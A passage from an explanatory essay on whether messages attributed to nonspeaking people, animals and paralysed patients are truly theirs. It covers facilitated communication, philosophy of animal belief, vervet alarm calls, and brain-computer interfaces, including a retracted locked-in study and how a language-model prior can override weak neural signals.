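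When no one disputes that a person now types alone, that person can confirm or correct what they seemed to write with a helper years ago. But their ability to type doesn't by itself show that they wrote the earlier messages or that the assisted method taught them to type. One of the Finnish children began to read and write short words after a year of facilitated communication, but the researchers could not tell whether the method had helped.

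AUCD's *TYPE Project* plans an automated system to teach nonspeaking people to type with one finger, partly so that they don't come to depend on a particular person. This would remove the helper's cues, although a language model that completed the user's text could add words the user didn't write.

### A bestseller, a commentary and a federal committee

The dispute became much more public in 2026. In January, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, called for more research, but not the kind their critics want. They wrote that "more message passing studies are not what we have in mind", and thought it too early for a randomised trial. Amaral, who edits the journal, had invited the commentary. Prizant first encountered facilitated communication in 1991, and describes his slow change of mind in *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*.

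The commentary fairly distinguishes teaching from authorship. A method might help someone learn to type even if the helper wrote most of the early messages, much as a parent may guide a child's hand while teaching handwriting. A message-passing test shows who is writing now, and only a study that follows learners for years could show how many become independent. But nobody should treat the early messages as the learner's own views if the helper may be writing them.

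Beals, Hemsley and colleagues responded in May with a letter, *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*. Jaswal and his co-authors replied with *Independent typers exist*.

Also in January, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several supporters of assisted spelling, including two nonspeaking people, to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which helps set federal priorities for autism research and policy. The committee badly needs what the two members know, but if their helpers write their messages, it isn't getting that knowledge, and nonspeaking people have less representation than they appear to have.

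In April, the novel *Upward Bound* became a New York Times bestseller. Its author, Woody Brown, is a nonspeaking autistic man who trained with Mukhopadhyay and communicates through a letterboard that his mother holds. The narrator attends a day programme for autistic adults. In a passage that Martin (2026) quotes in *Martin's Must-Reads*, he calls himself and another man "inmates". He thinks he probably understands the other man better than the staff do.

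Some readers take the book as proof of an inner life that others had overlooked, while critics doubt that Brown wrote it. Readers can't settle this from the text, because his mother has known him all his life and either of them could have written an accurate and moving account of his days. A fair test would be for Brown, if he were willing, to spell something his mother could not know. Until then, nobody has grounds to state as fact that he did or did not write the book.

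### Who has to prove what

Supporters often presume competence, which means they treat people as able to think and understand even when those people can't show it. Vosseller points out that people used to dismiss deaf people as cognitively impaired. Some evidence supports this presumption. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who is sceptical of assisted spelling, co-wrote a study suggesting that a quarter of nonspeaking autistic people understand more language than they can express, according to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism.

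But presuming that a person has something to say doesn't require presuming that a particular message is theirs. One can speak to a nonspeaking woman as an intelligent adult, explain her treatment to her and wait for her response, and still ask whether the words spelled on the letterboard are hers.

If a nonspeaking person does write her own messages and others stop listening, she may lose her education, her friendships and her only way to report pain or abuse. Critics recommend other communication aids, such as speech-generating devices and eye-controlled keyboards, but these don't work for everyone. The participants in Jaswal's eye-tracking study had received an average of more than 13 years of speech therapy before they tried a letterboard, and their parents said that neither speech nor other aids had allowed them to communicate effectively.

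Wrongly speaking for someone can also do terrible harm. In 1992, messages typed with a facilitator accused the father and brother of Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl, of sexual abuse. Lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist, to test the method. He showed Wheaton and her facilitator sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones, and every correct answer named what the facilitator had seen. jkancir recounts in *The Plastic Letter Board* that Julian Wendrow spent 80 days in jail in Michigan after similar accusations.

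People who believe a false message can also miss what the nonspeaking person is trying to communicate. Four of the Finnish children sometimes resisted facilitation with force or by spitting and kicking. They may have been tired or wanted it to stop. As long as the adults believed the typed sentences, they had less reason to pay attention to this behaviour.

*Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* argues that the failure of facilitated communication and the high stakes justify rejecting the letterboard methods until they pass a test. Jaswal and colleagues think this blanket dismissal wrongs people who may well be writing their own words. Both sides want to protect nonspeaking people, but they disagree about whether, while the evidence is missing, it is worse to risk dismissing a person's own words or attributing someone else's words to them.

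The burden of proof should fall mainly on whoever wants to act on a message attributed to a nonspeaking person. Unlike a speaking person, a nonspeaking person who is misquoted might have to object through the same helper who made the mistake. The amount of proof needed should depend on the consequences of acting on the message. If the message is a request for a walk, someone can offer a walk and see whether the person goes. An accusation, a change of medication or consent to sex needs confirmation that doesn't depend on the helper.

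Asking for an authorship test will sometimes mean doubting a person who did write the message. Supporters and critics could make that less likely by designing the tests with nonspeaking people and offering each test more than once. Someone who fails should still get lessons in typing and other ways to communicate, because failing may only mean that the helper and board used in the test don't work for them.

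## The view that there may be no exact want to translate

Supporters and critics of assisted spelling disagree about whose words appear on the letterboard, but both assume that the nonspeaking person has thoughts a sentence could express. Some philosophers doubt this of animals and very young infants. A dog whose collar sends "I want the bone you buried" may want something without having a thought as exact as that sentence. In that case, no experiment could show that the sentence matches the dog's thought word for word.

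### A rabbit runs past

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a similar doubt about human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of a people that no outsider has had contact with. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To check, she says "Gavagai?" whenever an animal appears and notes whether people agree.

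The speakers agree to "gavagai" whenever there is a rabbit. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a "temporal stage" of a rabbit, meaning a short stretch of its life, so anyone who points at one points at the others. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But she first has to know which local expression means "the same". If she translates that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", a yes fits "rabbit part" equally well. Quine called such translation choices analytical hypotheses. According to the encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman*, he thought that many sets of them would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

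Quine argued that because people learn a language by observing what others say and in what circumstances, nothing beyond such observable behaviour could fix what words mean. He then argued that two translation manuals can fit all of this behaviour and still contradict each other in countless places. If both claims are true, no fact makes either manual the right one. Dolan (1967), writing in a journal on machine translation, described this behavioural evidence as a real but "slack" constraint.

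*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* separates the claim that rival translation manuals exist from the more striking claim that no fact decides between them. One can accept the first and still think that one manual is correct, perhaps because of something in the speaker's mind. Watching which way whales turn could expose a translator that swaps "left" and "right", but Quine's rival manuals would all fit the whales' behavior.

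Rival translations often make no practical difference. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine's later discussion of a Japanese phrase for "five oxen", which contains a numeral, a noun and a small word called a classifier. The noun may mean "ox", with the classifier belonging to the numeral, or "cattle", with the classifier working like "head of" in "five head of cattle". Quine held that "there is no question of right and wrong" between these accounts, and a farmer who uses the phrase will get five animals either way. In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably slight. This is less reassuring for animal calls than for human languages, because Quine's villagers can at least answer questions.

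### Davidson on charity and language

Donald Davidson asked what an interpreter has to assume about a speaker's mind. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter faces a circle, because she has to know what the speaker believes to know what his sentences mean, and vice versa.

Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and fit together, and that he acts reasonably in light of them. She can apply only her own standards, so in effect she assumes that he largely agrees with her. Without charity she couldn't start, since a man who says "Gavagai" at the sight of a rabbit might believe that it is a teapot. But charity also means that part of every interpretation comes from the interpreter. Like the prior in Bayes' rule, charity influences the result most when there is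 little evidence, which is also when projection is most likely.

People usually provide more evidence of what they want by talking. In *Thought and talk* (1975), Davidson considers someone who pulls on both ends of a string. She may want to break it, or she may be struggling against herself to see which side wins. If she tells us she wants to break the string, we know which it is, whereas a dog that pulls on a rope can't tell us what it wants.

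Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought anyone watching would be right to say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak.

Davidson pointed out that the oak might also be the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe one without believing the other, but it is hard to see what could show which the dog believes. Davidson also doubted that a dog could have any belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, and can burn. The same goes for wanting the cat to come down from the tree.

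These points made him suspect that exact thoughts need language. His main argument, which Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out formally, has three premises:

1. A creature that wants, hopes or fears that something is the case must have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief, which includes understanding that a belief can be false.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief must have language.

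If all three are true, a creature without language can't want something to be the case. Davidson supported the second premise with an example. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none, he is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. For the third, he argued that we get the idea of a mistake by comparing our responses to something with another person's. Murphy's teaching note *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other is in a position to notice the error. Davidson thought that such comparisons could lead to the idea of truth only in creatures that communicate with each other.

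An obvious objection is that we explain and predict what dogs do by talking about their beliefs and wants. Davidson accepted this but denied that it shows dogs have either. Someone who knows nothing about engineering may have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's path than to say it wants to destroy the plane, but that explanation would still be wrong.

Davidson admitted that several steps of his argument were open to question, and he saw no reason to treat animals less kindly because they lack language. He argued against the claim that a dog has a want with the content of a sentence. The dog could still be in a state that disposes it to chase cats. The argument doesn't apply to a paralysed adult who still understands speech.

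### What Fido wants

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, raised a similar doubt without making language a requirement for belief. In his example, a dog named Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs there. The natural explanation is that Fido believes a meaty bone is buried there and wants to get it.

But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He might not be able to tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. Stich argues that we wouldn't attribute beliefs about bones to a man who was as hopelessly ignorant about them.

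Stich holds that we can state a creature's belief in our own words only if the creature has a broad network of related beliefs that largely matches ours. Fido, a dog, has no such network, so no English sentence gives the exact content of his belief. "Fido wants the bone" has the same problem because it uses the same concept of a bone.

The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that generations of animal psychologists might eventually discover the exact content of an animal's beliefs. Stich imagines that they find every combination of shape, texture and smell that makes Fido respond to something as a bone. "Fido believes there is a bone in front of him" would still credit him with too much knowledge of bones, and "Fido believes there is an object with these geometric and chemical properties" would credit him with a knowledge of chemistry. Even with all these findings, the researchers would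 have no sentence that states exactly what Fido believes.

Stich thinks our everyday concept of belief doesn't settle whether dogs have beliefs. He ends with a paraphrase of his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Dogs have states that work like beliefs, since they arise from perception and combine with desires to produce action, but we can't specify the content of those states. Stich doesn't conclude from this that dogs have no beliefs, because the same reasoning would deny beliefs to a future scientist whose theories are too strange for us to state.

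### Thought without language

Roskies disputes Davidson's second and third premises with evidence from young children. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I want the green monkey!", but most developmental psychologists think that children don't understand false beliefs until they are about four. If having the concept of belief requires understanding false beliefs, these children want things without having the concept, and the second premise is false. Some studies suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, and if those studies are right, the third premise is false.

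Davidson may have meant something less demanding, such as the ability to be surprised. Roskies answers with an experiment by Karen Wynn, who showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than when there were two. This shows that they expected something else, but infants, like adults, may look longer at an odd scene without thinking that they were mistaken. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against Davidson's argument than the talking toddlers are.

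In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen reject Davidson's and Stich's arguments because those arguments make human belief too intellectual and so set the bar for belief too high. Many people who order oysters know very little about them, and we still say they want oysters. Starzak and Newen propose that belief comes in degrees. One of their criteria is flexible use of information about the world, which researchers can test in animals.

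Other philosophers defend animal thought directly. José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), identifies an animal's beliefs by asking what would have to be true for its actions to get it what it wants, but he thinks an animal needs language to think about thoughts. Peter Carruthers holds that a creature can have beliefs and wants, even if nobody can put them into English, if it has separate states for information and for goals, and these combine to guide its actions. He thinks honeybees probably qualify. McGinn, in *Thinking and Speaking*, holds that animals need concepts, or something like them, to think, but don't need words.

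These are good reasons to think that a dog can have wants, but they don't give us an exact sentence for any of those wants. Carruthers can be right about how Fido's mind works even if Stich is right that the word "bone" attributes too much to Fido.

Daniel Dennett gave a different account of what makes such a sentence true. In his "intentional stance", an observer treats a creature as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts what it will do. Dennett thought that if the predictions are reliable, the creature has those beliefs and wants in the only sense that matters. *Animal Belief* (1998) objects, much as Davidson did, that the best explanation of Fido's behaviour may treat him as having beliefs he doesn't literally have.

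Even someone who rejects Dennett's view of belief can use his approach to limit how much detail a translation includes. "Fido wants what is under that patch of grass" predicts where Fido will dig. "Fido wants the bone that his master kindly saved for him" predicts nothing more about what he will do, so the added detail has no support. Where two descriptions predict equally well in every situation, Dennett agreed with Quine that no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

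Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) is about a different limit. Nagel argued that we can learn everything about how a bat's sonar works and still not know what it is like for the bat to perceive with it. But he was willing to attribute hunger and fear to bats in general terms. We can find out whether a bat is hunting a moth even if we never know what its hunger feels like.

### Signals that describe and direct

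When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. A translator might render the call as "Here's food" or "Come and eat". Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the call is a description and an instruction at once. She named such signals after the animal in *Doctor Dolittle* that faces both ways.

Her theory starts from a signal's function, which is roughly the effect that explains why animals keep producing it. Hens' calls have persisted because they bring chicks to food, so they direct the chicks to come. The calls can only serve this function if there is food, so they also describe where food is. A chick presumably acts on the call directly, without first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting its desire to eat and working out what to do.

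English has sentences like this too. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what the family does and telling the child to stop. But an animal signal of this kind is simpler than a description plus a command, because an animal needs some ability to reason from facts and goals before it can use a description or a command separately. On this view, "food here" and "come and eat" are two partial translations of one signal, so we don't have to choose between them.

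A behavior can also have a function that it fails to perform most of the time. We blink whenever something comes too close to our eyes, although this only occasionally keeps anything out. Similarly, an alarm call can be about eagles even if most of the calls are false alarms, so we can't find out what a call means just by counting what usually accompanies it.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2000) accepts that what natural selection has selected for is often somewhat vague, but argues that this vagueness is local and leaves most content fairly definite. For example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail when it notices a threat. In lecture notes on Millikan's theory, DeLancey explains that the slap means "danger" and not "big thing" because danger is the condition under which other beavers benefit from responding. However, this identifies the signal's function, which may differ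 from what the animal wants at that moment. A drongo giving a false alarm, for example, uses a call whose function is to warn, but the drongo may not want to warn anyone.

### One alarm call, three translations

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they often look up or run into the bushes. Someone might translate that call as "Eagle!", "Hide!" or "I am afraid". The three differ in some of their predictions:

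| Situation | "Eagle!" | "Hide!" | "I am afraid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leopard frightens the caller just as much | A different call | A different call if leopards require a different escape | The same call |
| The caller sees an eagle when no other monkey is near | No clear prediction | Silence | A call |
| The others have hidden, but the eagle is still there | More calls | No more calls | More calls while the fear lasts |
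| A listener is already under cover | The listener may still look up | No further response | The listener may become more alert |

The first row counts against "I am afraid", since vervets don't use one call for everything that frightens them. A defender of that translation could answer that fear of eagles sounds different from fear of leopards. But Dennett reported in 1983 that lone male vervets climb a tree in silence when they see a leopard, which suggests that the leopard call, at least, is more than an involuntary cry of fear. If lone monkeys are also silent when they see an eagle, the same would apply to the eagle call.

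Measuring the caller's heart rate would be of limited help, because the call might not be about fear even if vervets gave it only when they were afraid. People who shout "Fire!" are usually afraid, but they are telling others about the fire.

Quine's comparison of "Red" and "Ouch" shows why fear is also harder to check. An adult teaching a child to say "Red" can look at the same object as the child, but an adult teaching "Ouch" can't feel the child's pain and has to rely on signs such as wincing. Similarly, researchers can look at the sky to test "Eagle!" but have to rely on outward signs to test "I am afraid."

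Researchers could separate "Eagle!" from "Hide!" by watching listeners whose situations call for different responses. A mother whose infant is in the open might fetch it before taking cover, while a monkey deep in a bush might stay put and look up. "Eagle!" explains both responses better than "Hide!" does, if each monkey combines the information with its own situation and goals. Someone could revise the command to "Do whatever keeps you and your young safe from an eagle", but that command includes the description. If listeners always responded the same way, there would be no reason to separate the description from the command, and Millikan's account would fit best.

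None of the three translations includes what the caller wants from the others. "I want you to hide" does, and if it is correct, the caller should call more when its companions are exposed and stop once they are under cover. If it calls just as much when they are under cover, that translation has little support.

Some other differences in wording are easy to test. Researchers could fly models of eagles, vultures and harmless birds overhead to find out whether "large bird of prey" or "anything big in the sky" would be a better translation than "eagle". But no test could distinguish "eagle" from "attached eagle parts", because the monkeys never see one without the other.

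### Coarse claims and exact sentences

Part of Armstrong's answer to the problem of Fido's beliefs survives Stich's criticism. Armstrong suggested that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we use "master" and "door" to pick out a person and a thing, without implying that the dog thinks of them in those terms. Stich replied that ordinary English doesn't work quite like this, but he allowed that we could introduce a way of speaking that does. He rejected the hope of finding the exact content of the dog's belief.

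Claims about wants can work the same way. The Norwegian horses that touched a symbol to ask for a blanket may have had no concept of a blanket, but we can still say that most of them chose to have that object on their backs on a cold, wet day. The claim stays true if we call the object "the thing from the tack room", because the words only identify the object. A coarse claim like this describes what an animal seeks or avoids, and what the alternative is. Hutto (2013) even argues in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* that the most basic animal beliefs have no content that could be true or false. If the most basic wants are like that too, there is no exact sentence to translate, but animals still act on them.

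Tests can turn a coarse claim about what an animal wants into quite a detailed one. Suppose Fido pushes a heavy door equally hard for a real bone and for the flavoured plastic one, but ignores the whale's collarbone. Then "wants something that smells, tastes and feels like this" is a better description than "wants a bone". Further tests can narrow the description if researchers can create situations in which two versions of it predict different choices. Sometimes they can't, and there are also formal limits on inferring goals from behaviour.

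Even if Quine's argument is sound, it gives no reason to doubt that a dog without water wants to drink. Stich himself begins with desires of this kind, which generally grow stronger the longer they go unmet. A tester can measure how hard the dog will work to reach the bowl after two hours without water and after six. To justify the translation "I want the bone you buried for me", the tester would also need evidence that Fido distinguishes a bone buried for him from one buried for another dog, and that this affects what he wants.

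## Brain interfaces for paralysed people and the share a language model adds

A paralysed adult who understands speech can have an exact want, which is in doubt for a dog. The difficulty is getting the words out. A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into text, speech or commands, and many recent ones use a language model to fill in what the recording leaves unclear. Systems differ greatly in how much of the message comes from the person. The simplest use no language model and get a single yes or no from each scan.

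### Imagining tennis

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in *Science* on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a car crash five months earlier. Her doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which a person seems awake but shows no sign of awareness. While a scanner tracked blood flow in her brain, Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then rest. At other times they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Imagining tennis activated a region that helps plan movements, and imagining the house activated regions involved in navigation. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

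Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen's team answered that the activity lasted until they told her to rest, much longer than they would expect if she were only reacting to a word.

A 2010 study by Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues in *The New England Journal of Medicine* gave a better answer. They tested 54 patients with severe brain injuries and found five who could change their brain activity on request. One of the five then answered six questions about his family, such as his father's name, by imagining tennis for "yes" and the house for "no". Five answers were right, and the sixth scan showed neither pattern clearly. Someone guessing would get five out of five right about 3% of the time. An automatic response to the word "tennis" can't explain why the patterns matched the correct answers.

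After known-answer questions like these, researchers can ask ones that only the patient can answer. In 2012, Owen's team asked another man, Scott Routley, whether he was in pain, and the scan indicated that he wasn't. *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (Abdalmalak, Milej and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which researchers could check answers of this kind. The patient, who was almost completely paralysed, imagined a movement to answer yes when they asked about his name, whether he was in pain and whether he felt safe. He had regained some eye movement, and later gave the same three answers with his eyes.

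In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues published results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who didn't respond to commands at the bedside, 60, or 25%, followed them in a scanner, in an EEG test or in both. But only 43 of the 112 who responded at the bedside, or 38%, passed these brain tests. The tests therefore miss many people who can follow commands, and a failed test is weak evidence that a person isn't conscious.

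Following a command is also easier than holding a conversation. The review *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces for people with Disorders of Consciousness* calls the results for communication preliminary. In one study, two people diagnosed as vegetative answered some personal questions, but two other studies found no patient who could communicate usefully.

With yes/no questions, the experimenter supplies all the words. A patient who can answer "Are you in pain?" still can't report that his arm is trapped under him unless somebody thinks to ask.

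### The patients who seemed to say they were happy

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Some people with it eventually enter a completely locked-in state, in which they have no voluntary movement left to answer with, not even of the eyes. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people in or close to this state had answered questions through a cap that shines near-infrared light into the head and measures blood oxygen.

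With each family, the researchers prepared at least 200 questions with known answers, in pairs such as "You were born in Berlin" and "You were born in Paris", and 40 open questions, such as "You have back pain". After hearing each sentence, the patient thought "ja" or "nein" for 15 seconds. A classifier learned from the known answers how the signal differed between yes and no, then labelled the responses to the open questions as yes or no. The study reported that more than 70% of the answers were correct.

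Three of the patients also seemed to answer yes to "I love to live" and "Are you happy?", according to MIT Technology Review's *Reached Via a Mind-Reading Device, Deeply Paralyzed Patients Say They Want to Live*. The senior researcher, Niels Birbaumer, told the study's publisher, PLOS, that he hoped more patients would "decide for life" when they needed a ventilator. People might therefore have based life-and-death decisions on these answers.

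Even if the study's figures were correct, the evidence was weak. Three patients averaged 76% to 79% accuracy when they got feedback, but these averages covered only days when accuracy was above the chance threshold. They also included open questions, which had no ground truth. Each of these patients had only two sessions of open questions.

The researchers considered an answer fairly certain if a patient gave it seven times out of ten over a long period. Ten coin tosses produce at least seven heads or at least seven tails about 34% of the time. To check for consistency, they compared the answers to "I love to live" and "I rarely feel sad". A happy patient would answer yes to both, but so would a classifier biased towards "yes". "I often feel sad" would have been a better second statement, because a happy patient would answer no to it.

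### Why the statistics always found a difference

Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, where Birbaumer also worked, reanalysed the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He trained a classifier on nine tenths of each day's answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until he had tested it on every answer. Its average accuracy was 49.4%, and it was not significantly better than guessing on any of the 42 days.

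Chaudhary and colleagues had also reported a statistically significant difference between the signals for yes and no. Their cap measured blood oxygen through 20 channels, each covering a different spot on the head. According to Spüler, they averaged each channel's signal over all trials and sessions, then tested whether the 20 averages for yes differed from the 20 for no.

To see the error, suppose somebody wants to know whether Tuesdays are warmer than Mondays and hangs four thermometers in one room:

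| | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Thermometer 3 | Thermometer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 18.0 °C | 18.1 °C | 17.9 °C | 18.0 °C |
| Tuesday | 19.0 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.9 °C | 19.0 °C |

All four thermometers measured the same two days, so they show only that this Tuesday was warmer than this Monday. Four hundred thermometers would show no more than that. Yet a standard test that treats the thermometers as independent finds a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. To find out about Tuesdays in general, one has to compare many weeks and see how much the temperature varies between them.

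The signals from the cap's channels rose and fell together, so the channels were not independent measurements. The averages for yes and no will always differ slightly by chance, and seeing the same difference in 20 channels makes it look certain. When Spüler labelled the trials "yes" and "no" at random, the method still found a significant difference in all 10 relabellings, although a sound test at the usual 5% threshold should find one only about once in 20. When he averaged over the channels first and kept the variation between sessions, no patient showed a significant difference.

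Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019) defended the study in the same journal, in a response to Spüler's article. They objected that they had never averaged the channels together. This doesn't answer the criticism, because they confirmed that they had averaged each channel over trials and then over sessions, which removes the variation the test needs.

Their better argument is that completely locked-in people doze for much of the day, so a classifier that learns from a random mixture of a patient's data may be learning partly from sleep. Researchers could deal with this by using brain rhythms to exclude drowsy periods before they look at any answers. If they choose the periods or the method of analysis after seeing the accuracy, they can make chance results look like success. Chaudhary and colleagues also admitted that they had uploaded only 28 of one patient's 58 sessions, so Spüler had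 not had all the data.

Spüler suggested that the patients' slow brain rhythms might be a sign of impaired thinking. Chaudhary and colleagues called this kind of inference medically dangerous and replied that artificial ventilation could slow the rhythms. The classifier's failure doesn't show whether the patients' thinking was impaired, because it would fail either if they couldn't think of an answer or if the cap couldn't detect one.

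In September 2019, the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, found Birbaumer and Chaudhary guilty of scientific misconduct. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), they had not filmed all the examinations, although the paper said they had, and they had left out a lot of data without making this clear. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* (Neuroskeptic, 2019) describes a separate investigation by the university, in which investigators could get data for only eight of the twelve days the paper reported for one patient. A former colleague had warned Birbaumer in 2015 that a correct analysis found nothing significant.

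PLOS Biology retracted both the study and the defence in December 2019. Birbaumer took the DFG to court, and the two sides settled without a ruling on the facts. Both kept their opinions, and the sanctions ended early, in January 2023 (DFG, 2022). The DFG had never taken a position on whether the method could work, and nobody knows whether the three patients were happy.

### Spelling with a tone

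*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) reports the case of a German man in his thirties with ALS who had communicated with his eyes until February 2019. In March 2019, surgeons implanted two 64-electrode grids in his brain. Birbaumer was again the senior researcher.

For almost three months, the researchers found no consistent signal when they asked the man to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot. On day 86 they began turning the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone that rose when the neurons fired faster. They played him a target tone and asked him to match it. He could change his own tone on his first attempt, and matched the target on day 98. By day 106 he was choosing letters. A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he raised the tone for "yes" or lowered it for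 "no".

In the training rounds before spelling, he got 4,936 of 5,700 tones right, or 86.6%. The researchers worked with him on 135 days. On 28 of them he didn't match the tones well enough to start spelling, and on 63 he spelled nothing intelligible. On the other 44 days he wrote at about one character a minute.

He used many of his messages to say what he wanted. He asked for a head massage from his mother, goulash soup, a beer through his feeding tube and a loud album by the band Tool. He asked his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He also wanted a new bed and to go along to a barbecue the next day.

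This is much stronger evidence than the yes/no answers of 2017. A random yes or no is right half the time, so only careful statistics can tell a working channel from a broken one. With 30 options for each character, random choices would spell the twelve letters of "gulaschsuppe" about once in 500 quadrillion attempts. His failure on most days doesn't weaken the evidence much, because noise wouldn't produce readable German on the others.

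The messages still left some room for interpretation. Three of the researchers judged which ones were intelligible, and where words had errors, the family or an experimenter agreed on the meaning. One message reads "kop?f immerlqz gerad", which they translated as "head always straight". The paper prints his thanks on day 107 as "niels und seine birbaumer", while Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), who include Birbaumer, write in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* that he used the nickname "Birbäumchen". But because the paper gives the raw letters, readers can distinguish the man's spelling from the interpretation.

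He may also not have been completely locked in. Averaged over tens of trials, his eye movements still differed between yes and no, but too unreliably for him to communicate with them. The result shows that someone with almost no movement left can spell out wants, but because it comes from one patient, it doesn't show how many others could.

### From phonemes to sentences

People with some movement left can use much faster interfaces. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes one used by Casey Harrell, a man in his forties whose speech ALS had made unintelligible to strangers. He had 256 electrodes in the brain areas that control speaking. As he tried to talk, software estimated every 80 milliseconds which phoneme, or speech sound, he was attempting. A language model combined the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of 125,000,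 and two more language models picked the most likely sentence. The software then read it aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice.

On the first day, with a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got 99.6% of words right. With the full vocabulary it reached 90.2% on the second day and later 97.5%. Harrell spoke at about 32 words a minute, compared with 6 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse.

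The 97.5% accuracy was measured in a copying task, in which Harrell tried to say sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers knew the right words. In free conversation, they had to find out what he had meant. They did this for 925 of 1,189 sentences by asking him, using the context or looking at the decoded phonemes, and found that 3.7% of the words were wrong. Of these methods, only asking him is fully independent of the system. In one session they confirmed all 43 sentences with him, and 2.5% of the words were wrong. This small sample is the best evidence that the system is as accurate with his own sentences as with prompted ones.

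By late 2026, people were using these interfaces more in daily life. Harrell has used his at home for nearly two years without researchers operating it, according to Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again as Daughter Rediscovers the Voice* (2026). In September, the company Paradromics (2026) announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had gone from copying sentences to choosing her own words, and had talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

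Some systems now turn brain signals directly into speech, without producing text first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, did this for a 46-year-old man with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%, though experts still want to see tests in real time. A 58-year-old former singer sang a scale. Software that has to make a sound within 10 milliseconds can't use the rest of the sentence to choose a word, so a language model has less opportunity to change what the person says. Listeners have to guess more of the words themselves.

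### When the model's guess wins

Card and colleagues point out that neural activity was the only input to their language models. That is true of each sentence, but the models also contain what they learned from large amounts of other people's text. A typical decoder gives each candidate sentence a score:

score = log P(signals | sentence) + α · log P(sentence)

The first part measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals. P(sentence) is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence, much like the prior in Bayes' rule. The engineers choose the weight α.

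Suppose a woman tries to say "I'm now in pain". Her signals are five times as likely if she is attempting "now" as if she is attempting "not", but the language model gives "I'm not in pain" a probability of 95% and "I'm now in pain" 5%. With α = 1, "I'm not in pain" scores 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and "I'm now in pain" scores 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The system therefore outputs "I'm not in pain" with a probability of 79%, although the signals alone would have made "now" 83% likely.

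If her signals are always this weak, the system will output "not" every time, like the translator that always outputs "hungry". The system's average accuracy may still be high, but it will be wrong whenever she is in pain, which is when the message matters most to a carer.

Better recordings solve the problem, since the system chooses "now" once the signals favour it by more than 19:1. Engineers can also reduce α. At α = 0.5, the model's odds for "not" fall from 19:1 to about 4.4:1, and the system chooses "now" by a narrow margin. But it will then make more mistakes in ordinary sentences, where the model's guess usually helps.

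### Inner speech and ready-made replies

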